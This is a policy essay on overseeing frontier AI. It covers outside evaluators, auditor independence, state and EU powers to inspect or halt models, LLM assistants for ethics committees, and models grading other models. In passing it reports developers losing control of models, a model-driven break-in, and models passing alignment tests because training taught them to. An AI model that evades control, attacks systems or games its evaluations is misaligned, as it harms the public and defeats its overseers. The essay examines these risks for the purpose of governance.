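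| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI | Internal test results | OpenAI decides | Nothing |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees | Trustees may not directly own shares | Notice of some major decisions | No reasoned decisions so far | No release directly, but it elects most of the board |
| Meta's Oversight Board | At first Meta and the co-chairs | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Case material | Reasoned decisions | Meta's decision on a single post |
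| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors | Much of what employees see | Findings, after redaction | Nothing |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Both companies invest | Much of what employees see | No settled rules | Nothing |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The developer | The developer | No common standard | No common standard | Nothing |
| Financial auditor of a listed US company | Independent directors | The client | Accounts and records | A signed opinion | Approval of the accounts |

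METR's payment arrangements make it more independent than a financial auditor, but it has less power. The lack of power is the more serious problem, because a financial auditor's client needs the auditor's signature, while a developer can release a model without an evaluator's. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for federal legislation to cover embedded evaluators.

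Who pays an auditor still matters, and there is good experimental evidence on how to reduce the conflict of interest. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a reform of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. Under the reform, auditors worked at factories assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one.

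### Missing standards and missing auditors

The Gujarat reform worked partly because a second inspector could remeasure the same chimney. AI evaluators often have nothing so definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra still thinks outside groups should do this work. Her argument is a reason to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other researchers can develop the missing standards, and it makes Anthropic's November redactions look like a greater loss.

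Transluce's *Governance* page lists AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025 to set minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. METR and SecureBio are among the early adopters. Such a standard can establish that an evaluator was free to speak, but the evaluator may still have used a bad test. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who led the 2019 report on GPT-2's staged release and now heads policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about the METR arrangement, telling TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

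Auditors with the necessary expertise are scarce. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. A team of six cannot come close to this at a company the size of Anthropic. The people who could fill the gaps are often those developers most want to hire, at salaries a charity would struggle to match. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in for METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents.

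Six companies now have to find auditors by the end of December. METR worked with four of them in its spring pilot, so they may well turn to the same few organisations. That would make developers easier to compare, but one organisation's blind spots could then affect most of the industry. The companies could instead hire large consulting firms, which have more people and more business to lose. In either case, each company should publish its auditor's contract, since this would not reveal how to build a better model. The disclosure should include the fee, any other business between the company and the auditor, the access granted and who decides on redactions.

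## Authority: what public bodies can require or stop

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw. A public body can have powers that a developer cannot take away. The FDA, for example, receives the plan for a new drug trial in advance and can stop the trial from starting. No American regulator routinely decides whether a company may train, use or release a language model.

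### Six powers

The powers a public body may have, from weakest to strongest, are to advise, test a model by invitation, demand documents, require an audit, impose a fine, and block a model's use or release.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, the state's law on frontier models. Earlier drafts of the law would have let the Attorney General set those definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), but the final version leaves any change to the Legislature.

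The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models at developers' invitation. In late 2024, the UK institute and CAISI's predecessor tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Such tests can be demanding, as the UK institute's work on GPT-6 Astra showed, but a developer can decline them or release the model regardless of the results.

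The other bodies have legal powers, though few of them can examine a model directly:

| Body | Strongest power | Before release | During internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test by invitation | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| CAISI | Test by invitation | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receive required documents | No right to test | Receives risk summaries, normally every three months |
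| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand documents and testimony, and seek orders | Only when investigating a suspected violation | Only when investigating a suspected violation |
| Illinois, under SB 315 | Require an annual audit from 2028 | Audit not tied to a release | Audit not tied to a model's stage of use |
| Attorneys general of California and New York | Seek fines in court | No routine right to test | No routine right to test |
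| EU AI Office | Restrict or withdraw a model | Normally receives a report from developers who follow the EU's code | Unclear |

A public body can have a strong power but lack the weaker powers that would help it use the strong one well. SB 53 lets California seek a fine from a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but does not let the state order an audit to check whether the developer has complied.

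### What three states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

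The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

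California requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators. Californians can therefore read more than Europeans can, but no official is responsible for deciding whether the summary is good enough.

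Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. This makes a company's promises legally binding, which is an advance on voluntary frameworks. But the company writes those promises itself, and vague ones are harder to violate. It may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

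New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

SB 315 in Illinois takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's legislators had planned audits from 2030 but dropped them to reduce opposition to SB 53, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. An annual audit can reveal that a company has ignored its framework for months, but it is too infrequent to inform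 most decisions about a particular model, since developers now release several a year.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body considered here, and exercises them through its AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53.

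Because the AI Office does not approve models in advance, it has to notice a problem in the developer's report or learn of one elsewhere, and then build a case. Withdrawing a model would also do little about copies of its published weights.

The AI Office also needs enough skilled people to use its powers. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, made this point at a summit in India in February 2026, saying that the office must be able to operate at the same level as the very powerful companies it supervises (Digital Watch, *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*, 2026).

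### A dangerous ability in a model used in-house

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large Californian developer finds that one of its models can break into well-protected corporate networks without human help. Staff use the model for research, but nobody outside the company has access to it. The model has shown this ability only on a simulated network and has harmed no one.

The company would probably not have to tell California straight away. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". The dangerous test result fits none of the law's four kinds of incident, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life also applies only to critical safety incidents.

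The company's assessment should eventually reach the Office of Emergency Services in a summary. SB 53 requires developers to send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. If the company had sent its last summary on 28 February, the office might not receive this one until the end of May. The office must keep the summary confidential, and the law does not require it to reply.

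New York's 72-hour deadline would not help much, because all three states use the same four kinds of incident, according to Arnold and Llerena. The Illinois auditor would not start work until 2028. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute would learn of the result only if the company told them.

It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act imposes duties on a company for a model it has not released, and the company's lawyers could find support for either answer. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, but that duty depends on the model's training, not on test results. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, generally excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It makes an exception for models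 with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it also excludes models used before release only for research, development and prototyping.

An employee might tell the authorities sooner. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds the problem while doing other work must rely on California's general whistleblower law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies, and an analysis published by the California Legislature confirms that contractors lost the protection. This matters a lot if they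 do some of the testing.

None of the three state laws lets an official order the company to stop using the model, so that decision rests with the company. California can seek a fine of up to $1 million if staff keep using the model after the company's own framework requires a halt. But if the framework allows continued use with extra monitoring, the company can legally do that.

OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would only partly close this gap. The Next Web quotes the company as saying the law should cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A successful attack on a simulated network might count, but a discovery that the model could help design a biological weapon would not. A better rule would require developers to report, within a few days, any finding that a model has reached one of their own capability thresholds.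 Because the developer defined those thresholds, it could not easily claim to have missed the significance of the result.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. It leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

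California's SB 53 gives no agency a right to inspect a model or enter a company's offices. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's provisions on governance and accountability as "vague" because it creates no dedicated regulator and requires no independent audit.

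Outsiders can read the published frameworks and system cards, but not most of what companies have filed with the state. Incident reports and summaries of in-house risk are exempt from California's public records law. Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. The report could show how many incidents companies reported, but a low number might mean either that little went wrong or that most problems didn't meet the criteria for reporting.

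The second explanation already has some support. In 2026, developers disclosed dozens of cases in which they had lost control of a model. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state judged the Hugging Face break-in to be below the reporting threshold. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considered it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had met the threshold. Companies can hardly know what to report if officials disagree about the best-known case.

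Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to improve its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify choices the state must make early, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. These priorities are sensible, and getting enough information is the most pressing because a regulator can't learn from incidents it doesn't know about.

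Newsom went further eight days after the study appeared. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Some of these ideas were in the bill Newsom had vetoed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

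In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. It would also lower the threshold for catastrophic harm from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The lower threshold would not have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, because nobody was hurt. The bill's separate duty to disclose incidents in which developers lose control would be more useful.

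### Review after harm

California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California could sue despite the apparent gap in SB 53 because the law leaves a developer's other legal duties in place.

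A lawsuit can reveal much more than a quarterly summary, because the state can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over internal documents and let lawyers question its staff under oath. But California sued four months after the break-in, and large cases often take years. A court also considers what one company did on one occasion, so its judgement may have little bearing on the models the company is using by then. The main preventive value of a lawsuit is that other developers may take more care if they expect to be sued.

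The FTC can investigate before anyone proves harm. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded information from both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

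The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, such as advertising a model as safe when the company's own tests suggest otherwise. It applies less well to a model used only in-house, because the company may have told customers nothing about it. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain orders with serious consequences. In 2021, for example, a settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

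### Stalled bills in Congress

Congress could give a federal agency the power to block a model, and senators considered doing so in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. Talks between the parties had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

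*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pressing for it. A single objection is enough to stop a bill when its sponsor asks the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, so the episode is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for it.

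Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. One national standard would spare developers from following several state laws, but without federal power to inspect or block models, it could leave the public with less protection than the states now provide. Three years is also a long time in this field, where ChatGPT had been public for only a year in December 2023.

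### How much power to give

Part of the case for stronger powers comes from developers' own statements. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who spoke alongside Benifei, pointed out that heads of leading companies say they want to take further safety measures but feel unable to because of competition. A rule that binds every developer would reduce that pressure. The Next Web reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with mandatory standards and a way to pause development. Companies may have their own reasons for such requests, including a wish to look responsible, but the gaps they describe are still real.

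Opponents of detailed rules argue that they would soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The pace of change is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one against a right to inspect models, because that right would remain useful however the models changed.

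Another worry is capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by technology companies. According to the Legislature's analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of in-house models confidential. Giving a regulator stronger powers would give companies more reason to seek influence, but California's experience shows that limiting a law's powers does not prevent lobbying.

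The effect on competitiveness is harder to judge. Developers have sometimes released frontier models late in the EU and UK, or not at all, according to the summary of a June 2026 study by Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues at GovAI. Delays deprive people and businesses of useful tools. The AI Act cannot explain all the delays, since it does not apply in the UK. A state that acted alone might lead developers to train their models elsewhere, and strict American rules would not bind Chinese developers, whose best open models are only months behind. These are stronger reasons for federal law and international agreement than for leaving the decision to each company.

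The shortage of expertise is the most serious practical objection. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes lawmakers who want mandatory audits but are still learning what evaluators do. Public bodies must also compete with developers for specialists. One writer of the Carnegie study has since moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI.

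California has chosen to rely partly on private auditors. Governor Newsom has signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813, which provides for independent organisations to assess models. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a plan for a commission to set two standards, one for compliance with the law and a higher one for safety. Using private auditors would give the state access to more skilled people than it could employ, but it would still need its own experts to recognise a poor audit.

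Public bodies should get a right to inspect models, including those used only in-house, before they get a general power to block them. Inspection does less damage if officials are wrong, and it would help them learn enough to use stronger powers well. An emergency shutdown power is still worth having for a model that is already attacking other people's systems, because there may be no time for a lawsuit. The law could limit the harm from a mistaken order by making it expire after two weeks unless a court renews it.

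## Language models as assistants to ethics reviewers

Committees, auditors and regulators struggle to find enough qualified reviewers, and some researchers think language models could do part of the work. Most of their proposals concern research ethics committees, which spend much of their time reading long applications and checking them against rules.

### Four different jobs

Suppose a hospital applies for ethical approval to test a chatbot that coaches people with diabetes between appointments. A language model could check that the application is complete, for instance that it includes a consent form. It could extract facts, such as how many patients will take part and how long the hospital will keep their conversations. It could raise ethical concerns, such as the risk that a patient might follow bad advice about insulin at night, when no nurse is watching. Finally, it could decide whether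 the study may go ahead.

A language model's mistakes get harder to notice as its job moves from checking for missing forms to extracting numbers, spotting ethical concerns and making decisions. A board member can quickly see that a form is missing, and can compare an extracted number with the page it came from. But nothing in the file shows that a concern was overlooked, and people may never agree on whether a decision was right. A model's success at checking forms and extracting numbers is therefore weak evidence that it can do the other two jobs.

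*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) sorts proposed uses of AI by stage of review. The uses for initial screening include looking for ethical issues and suggesting a category of review, and those for ethics assessment include a preliminary weighing of risks and benefits. A board that is short of time could easily adopt that preliminary weighing as its decision.

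### The Chat-IRB proposal

*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed plan. It argues that each board should have its own version of a model, because a general-purpose model has too little information about a particular board's rules and history. Developers would fine-tune an existing model twice, first on the law, guidance and literature of research ethics, and then on one institution's policies and past decisions. The training material would include old applications, decision letters and meeting minutes.

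For each application, software would also search a store of current rules and earlier decisions and add the relevant passages to the model's instructions, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Staff could then update a rule without retraining the model, and board members could see which documents the model had used.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe four uses for a language model in ethics review. It would screen new applications for gaps and recommend exemption, expedited review or review by the full board. It would write a preliminary report with relevant precedents and a tentative assessment of risks and benefits. It would compare the board's proposed decision with past ones and flag any inconsistency. During meetings, members could ask it for precedents or guidance. Humans would still make the difficult judgements and the final decision.

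The consistency check is the best of these ideas. Boards often have no searchable record of their own decisions, and the model would only have to find a precedent, which the board could then follow or explain its reasons for not following. Recommending a category is riskier than it sounds, because if staff accept a mistaken recommendation of exemption, the full board may never see the study. The screening tool would then in effect have made the decision.

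Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that training a model on past reviews would partly make up for its lack of human empathy and judgement, because the records contain examples of both. But they also complain that boards document their reasoning poorly, so the records may contain much less judgement than the meetings did. They would then test the model partly by comparing its output with the board's earlier decisions, and a model that had learned the board's mistakes would do well on that comparison.

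### What the tests measured

The evidence is best for checking documents against a list. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot answered 32 standard questions about the participant information sheets in each of six clinical trial applications, using the standards of the UK's Health Research Authority. Two reviewers, who did not know which model had produced which answer, rated 78% of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 57% of ChatGPT's and 45% of Copilot's. Claude took about 7 minutes on average, ChatGPT 14 and Copilot 23. All three sometimes made things up, Claude least often.

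In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) at Hokkaido University in Japan tested how accurately GPT-4 and GPT-4o extract facts from Japanese clinical research documents. They ran each task ten times. Both models extracted the study's design and its risks and benefits accurately in every run. GPT-4o extracted the study's aims and background accurately in 80% of runs and GPT-4 in 30%, and the remaining answers were partly accurate. With only ten runs per model, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the models were equally good.

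One person assessed all the Hokkaido answers, and nobody compared them with a committee's work. Both models are well out of date, so the scores matter less than the kinds of errors they made. One model shortened "trastuzumab BS", a near-copy of a cancer drug, to "trastuzumab", the original drug. The wording of the instructions also affected the answers. With customised instructions, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants every time. With standard ones, it listed between three and eight, including compensation for health risks and protection of personal information. A board that counted such safeguards as benefits could approve a study whose risks outweigh its real benefits.

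Products on the market may be worse than the models in these tests. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review of research applications* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary review in which Kwon and colleagues examined 42 chatbots built to help with IRB applications. Only four had any training specific to that purpose, and one of those was trained on a single consent form. Only five could describe what a board does, what research it reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

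### Raising concerns

The most informative test of the third job is a small one involving researchers at Wellesley College in the United States. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) used a real proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online. Two ethicists each reviewed the proposal, and then GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times under nearly the same instructions.

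One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, but they had only three in common: bias in the data, privacy and the vulnerability of children. All ten model reports included those three, as well as the question of whether the researchers could justify going without informed consent, which only one ethicist had raised. Seven of the ten reports mentioned data security, which both ethicists had missed.

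This is a good result for the models, though the instructions made the task easier by listing common categories of concern, including privacy, consent and vulnerable groups. The models also found six to nine issues every time, and Hey and colleagues suspect that this reflects the usual length of a model's answer more than the proposal.

One of the ethicists asked whether the project involved human subjects at all, but none of the models' responses included this question. The college's own board had approved the project as exempt. If a model's response is based on the assumption that review is necessary, it can list sensible concerns and still omit the question that comes first under the Common Rule.

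### Disagreement between models

If a board uses a model to help with decisions, the choice of model matters. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave 60 short medical dilemmas to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. They asked each model for a yes or no answer to each dilemma three times. Pairs of models gave the same answer in 79% of comparisons.

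Agreement was lowest on research ethics, at 60%. Corrected for chance, the score was 0.18, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only nine cases involved research ethics, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. The low agreement is still a poor sign for the use that matters most to a research ethics committee.

Llama-3-8B gave the same answer all three times in every case. In 19 cases, a single model disagreed with the other four, and in 13 of those it was Llama. Mitsuyama and colleagues set no correct answers, so the majority may sometimes have been wrong. Unless both answers were acceptable, either Llama or the other four were wrong in each of those 13 cases, and Llama's consistency doesn't show which. The dilemmas had a median length of 18 words, far shorter than a real application.

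### A simulated committee

*Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system from Fudan University in Shanghai. For simple studies, it breaks regulations into rules that specify who must do what and under which conditions. It selects every rule that might apply, searches the application for evidence, and reports whether the study complies. The system makes most of its mistakes in the conditions, so experts correct these.

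For difficult studies, Mirror simulates a committee in which separate agents play an ethicist, a doctor, a lawyer, a representative of society and other members. Each agent lists concerns and then debates them with another agent that plays the researcher. This may produce a fuller list than one agent would, but the agent playing the researcher can only guess at facts missing from the application, and the agent representing society is not accountable to any community. The agents also all take ethical guidance from the same underlying model, so they are much less independent than a committee of people.

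Ding and colleagues trained that underlying model on about 41,000 questions and answers about ethics and regulation, and its test results bear on whether ethics review needs a specialised system. When models had to answer directly, it scored 76% on general research ethics, and GPT-4.1 scored 73%. When models could reason first, it scored 69%, while DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model about 80 times as large, scored 83%. On questions about regulations, DeepSeek-R1 scored 82% and the specialised model 63%.

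A board that spends a year building its own model could find that a newer general model does better. Giving a strong general model access to the local rules therefore seems better than fine-tuning, although a board would have to run it on secure computers. Applications can contain details that identify a small community, and Hosseini and colleagues warn that uploading applications to a commercial service could break the researchers' promises of confidentiality.

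### The missing comparison

None of these tests compares a model's verdict with a real committee's decision on the same application. Ding and colleagues come closest. They removed identifying details from 100 real applications, and experts marked the rules each one broke. The researchers report that Mirror's assessments were better and more consistent than those of general-purpose models, but the standard was the experts' marking, not a committee's decision. For committee review, they had to use ten invented proposals because records of real deliberations are not public.

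A hospital could run the missing trial by giving a model and a second committee last year's applications without the decisions. It would be encouraging if the model disagreed with the first committee no more often than the second committee did. Agreement with the first committee is only useful if that committee was right, so the hospital should also check which of the three had predicted the complaints and injuries that followed.

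### Should models do more of the reviewing?

The case for delegating more ethics review to language models is that they are faster and more consistent than committees.

Committees are expensive and cause delays. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which boards' annual budgets ranged from about $295,000 to $2.5 million. But Porsdam Mann and colleagues attribute some of the delay to incomplete applications and researchers' late replies. A model can help with both problems without making any judgments. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) presents a tool for social science applicants that returns a report in 30 to 60 seconds, so they can fix problems before a committee sees the proposal.

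Inconsistency is also a problem, as the two Wellesley ethicists showed, but some of it is useful. Together, their separate lists covered 12 issues, more than either found alone. Committees may also have good reasons to differ, because the same study can be riskier for one community than for another.

Models are quick, but their judgments are uniform only if everyone uses the same model with the same instructions, as the Hokkaido test and the 60 dilemmas showed. A hospital could get a different answer by changing its model supplier, and a researcher could try several models until they got an approval.

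If every committee used the same model, the uniformity would clearly help with questions that have a settled answer, such as whether a consent form mentions the right to withdraw. It would be dangerous for judgements that might be wrong. If 100 committees each have a one in five chance of missing a particular flaw, about 80 will object to it, and the other 20 may hear about it. If all 100 rely on a model that misses the flaw, none will object, and there will be no disagreement to investigate.

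Defenders can reply that an error in a shared model is easier to correct because one repair fixes it everywhere, though somebody has to find the error first. Grohmann adds that training on a committee's decisions could reinforce its biases, such as the suspicion of interviews and other qualitative methods that some social scientists see in medical committees. The model would then repeat a biased committee's own opinion while appearing to support it independently.

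Hosseini and colleagues conclude that humans must always make the final decision because it involves value judgements. On this view, even a very accurate model would lack the standing to decide what risks other people should run. The principle is sound, but a person can sign off on a model's decision without exercising their own judgement. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that committee members will defer to a model that seems logical and authoritative. Hey and colleagues consider the loss of skill a low risk among researchers who use such tools, since most of them do so little ethical thinking now. That may be right, but committee members have more skill to lose.

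An easy precaution is for board members to write down their own concerns before they see the model's list. The board could also track how often it departs from the model's advice. If it never does, someone should find out whether the advice is consistently excellent or the members have stopped thinking for themselves.

Researchers can also expect the board to catch errors while the board relies on them to have done their work properly, as *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* describes. If both use the same model, it may miss the same error twice. One US board now asks applicants whether they used AI to write the protocol, so it at least knows which protocols to check more closely.

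Financial incentives could lead boards to delegate more to language models than the evidence supports. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports that some critics worry commercial boards would put efficiency first. A company paid per application gains from every hour it saves, while participants suffer most of the harm if a review misses a risk.

### When a developer's model reviews its other models

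A hospital board can choose a model from a company with no stake in the study. But frontier developers often use one of their own models to monitor or grade another. They have little choice about automating some of this work, since people cannot read everything that thousands of agents write. As a result, the developer supplies both the reviewer and the model under review, and wants a favourable result.

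*Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a study of false claims by scientific agents, uses one model to judge the others' work and replaces it whenever it would have to judge its own. Developers should go further and use a judge from another company, because two models from one company may share training data and blind spots. A developer could keep its secrets by running a rival's downloadable model on its own computers. That judge might be less capable than the model it was checking, so the developer should use it alongside an in-house judge.

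Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in US administrative law, which has long dealt with a similar problem. Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does but may drift from their purpose, and courts must oversee decisions they are poorly equipped to make themselves.

The law handles this with limits and procedures. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates major questions. The agency must consider the evidence, take public comments and give the reasons it had when it decided. A court can check all this without knowing whether the agency reached the best answer.

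Caputo applies the same approach to AI. Under clear instructions, a model might propose when a developer should run a full set of safety tests, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. The model might also decide where to send the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, but a human would have to approve large changes. Humans might have to keep control of some questions, such as how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

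This division is sensible, but the analogy is weakest where developers need it most, because a court is independent of the agency it reviews, while the same management at an AI company can write the principle, choose the reviewing model and hear any objection to its findings. The requirement for true reasons is also hard to meet. Caputo hopes that reading a model's chain of thought and studying its internal workings could reveal more about its reasons than anyone can learn about a human official's motives. But a chain of thought does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, as Grohmann notes.

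Accountability would therefore require more than a developer can provide by itself. A named person should be responsible for each decision, with enough time to examine the model's advice and the authority to reject it. The developer should keep the reviewing model's version, instructions, evidence and output so that an outside evaluator can repeat the review. The evaluator should also be free to change the instructions, since small changes can alter the result. People affected by a decision need a way to submit evidence and appeal the outcome to a human.

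The evaluator could also plant known problems among the files and count how many the reviewing model finds. The test would cover only the kinds of problem that someone had thought to plant, so people would still need to read a random sample of the files the model passed.

A developer can safely give a reviewing model more power to stop work than to approve it. If the model wrongly pauses a training run, the company loses some time and money, but if it wrongly clears a dangerous one, the harm may be irreversible. The model could therefore pause a run on its own, while only a person who had looked at the evidence could restart it.

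## AI systems as possible subjects of ethical protection

The Common Rule protects only living people, so no committee has to consider how an experiment might affect a language model. Some philosophers and at least one frontier developer think this omission could prove serious, because a future model might be a moral patient, meaning that its own interests would count morally.

### The argument for precaution

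The argument for reviewing how people treat models rests on three premises: some near-future AI systems have a realistic chance of being moral patients, a realistic chance of seriously harming a moral patient calls for precaution, and ethics review would be a proportionate precaution.

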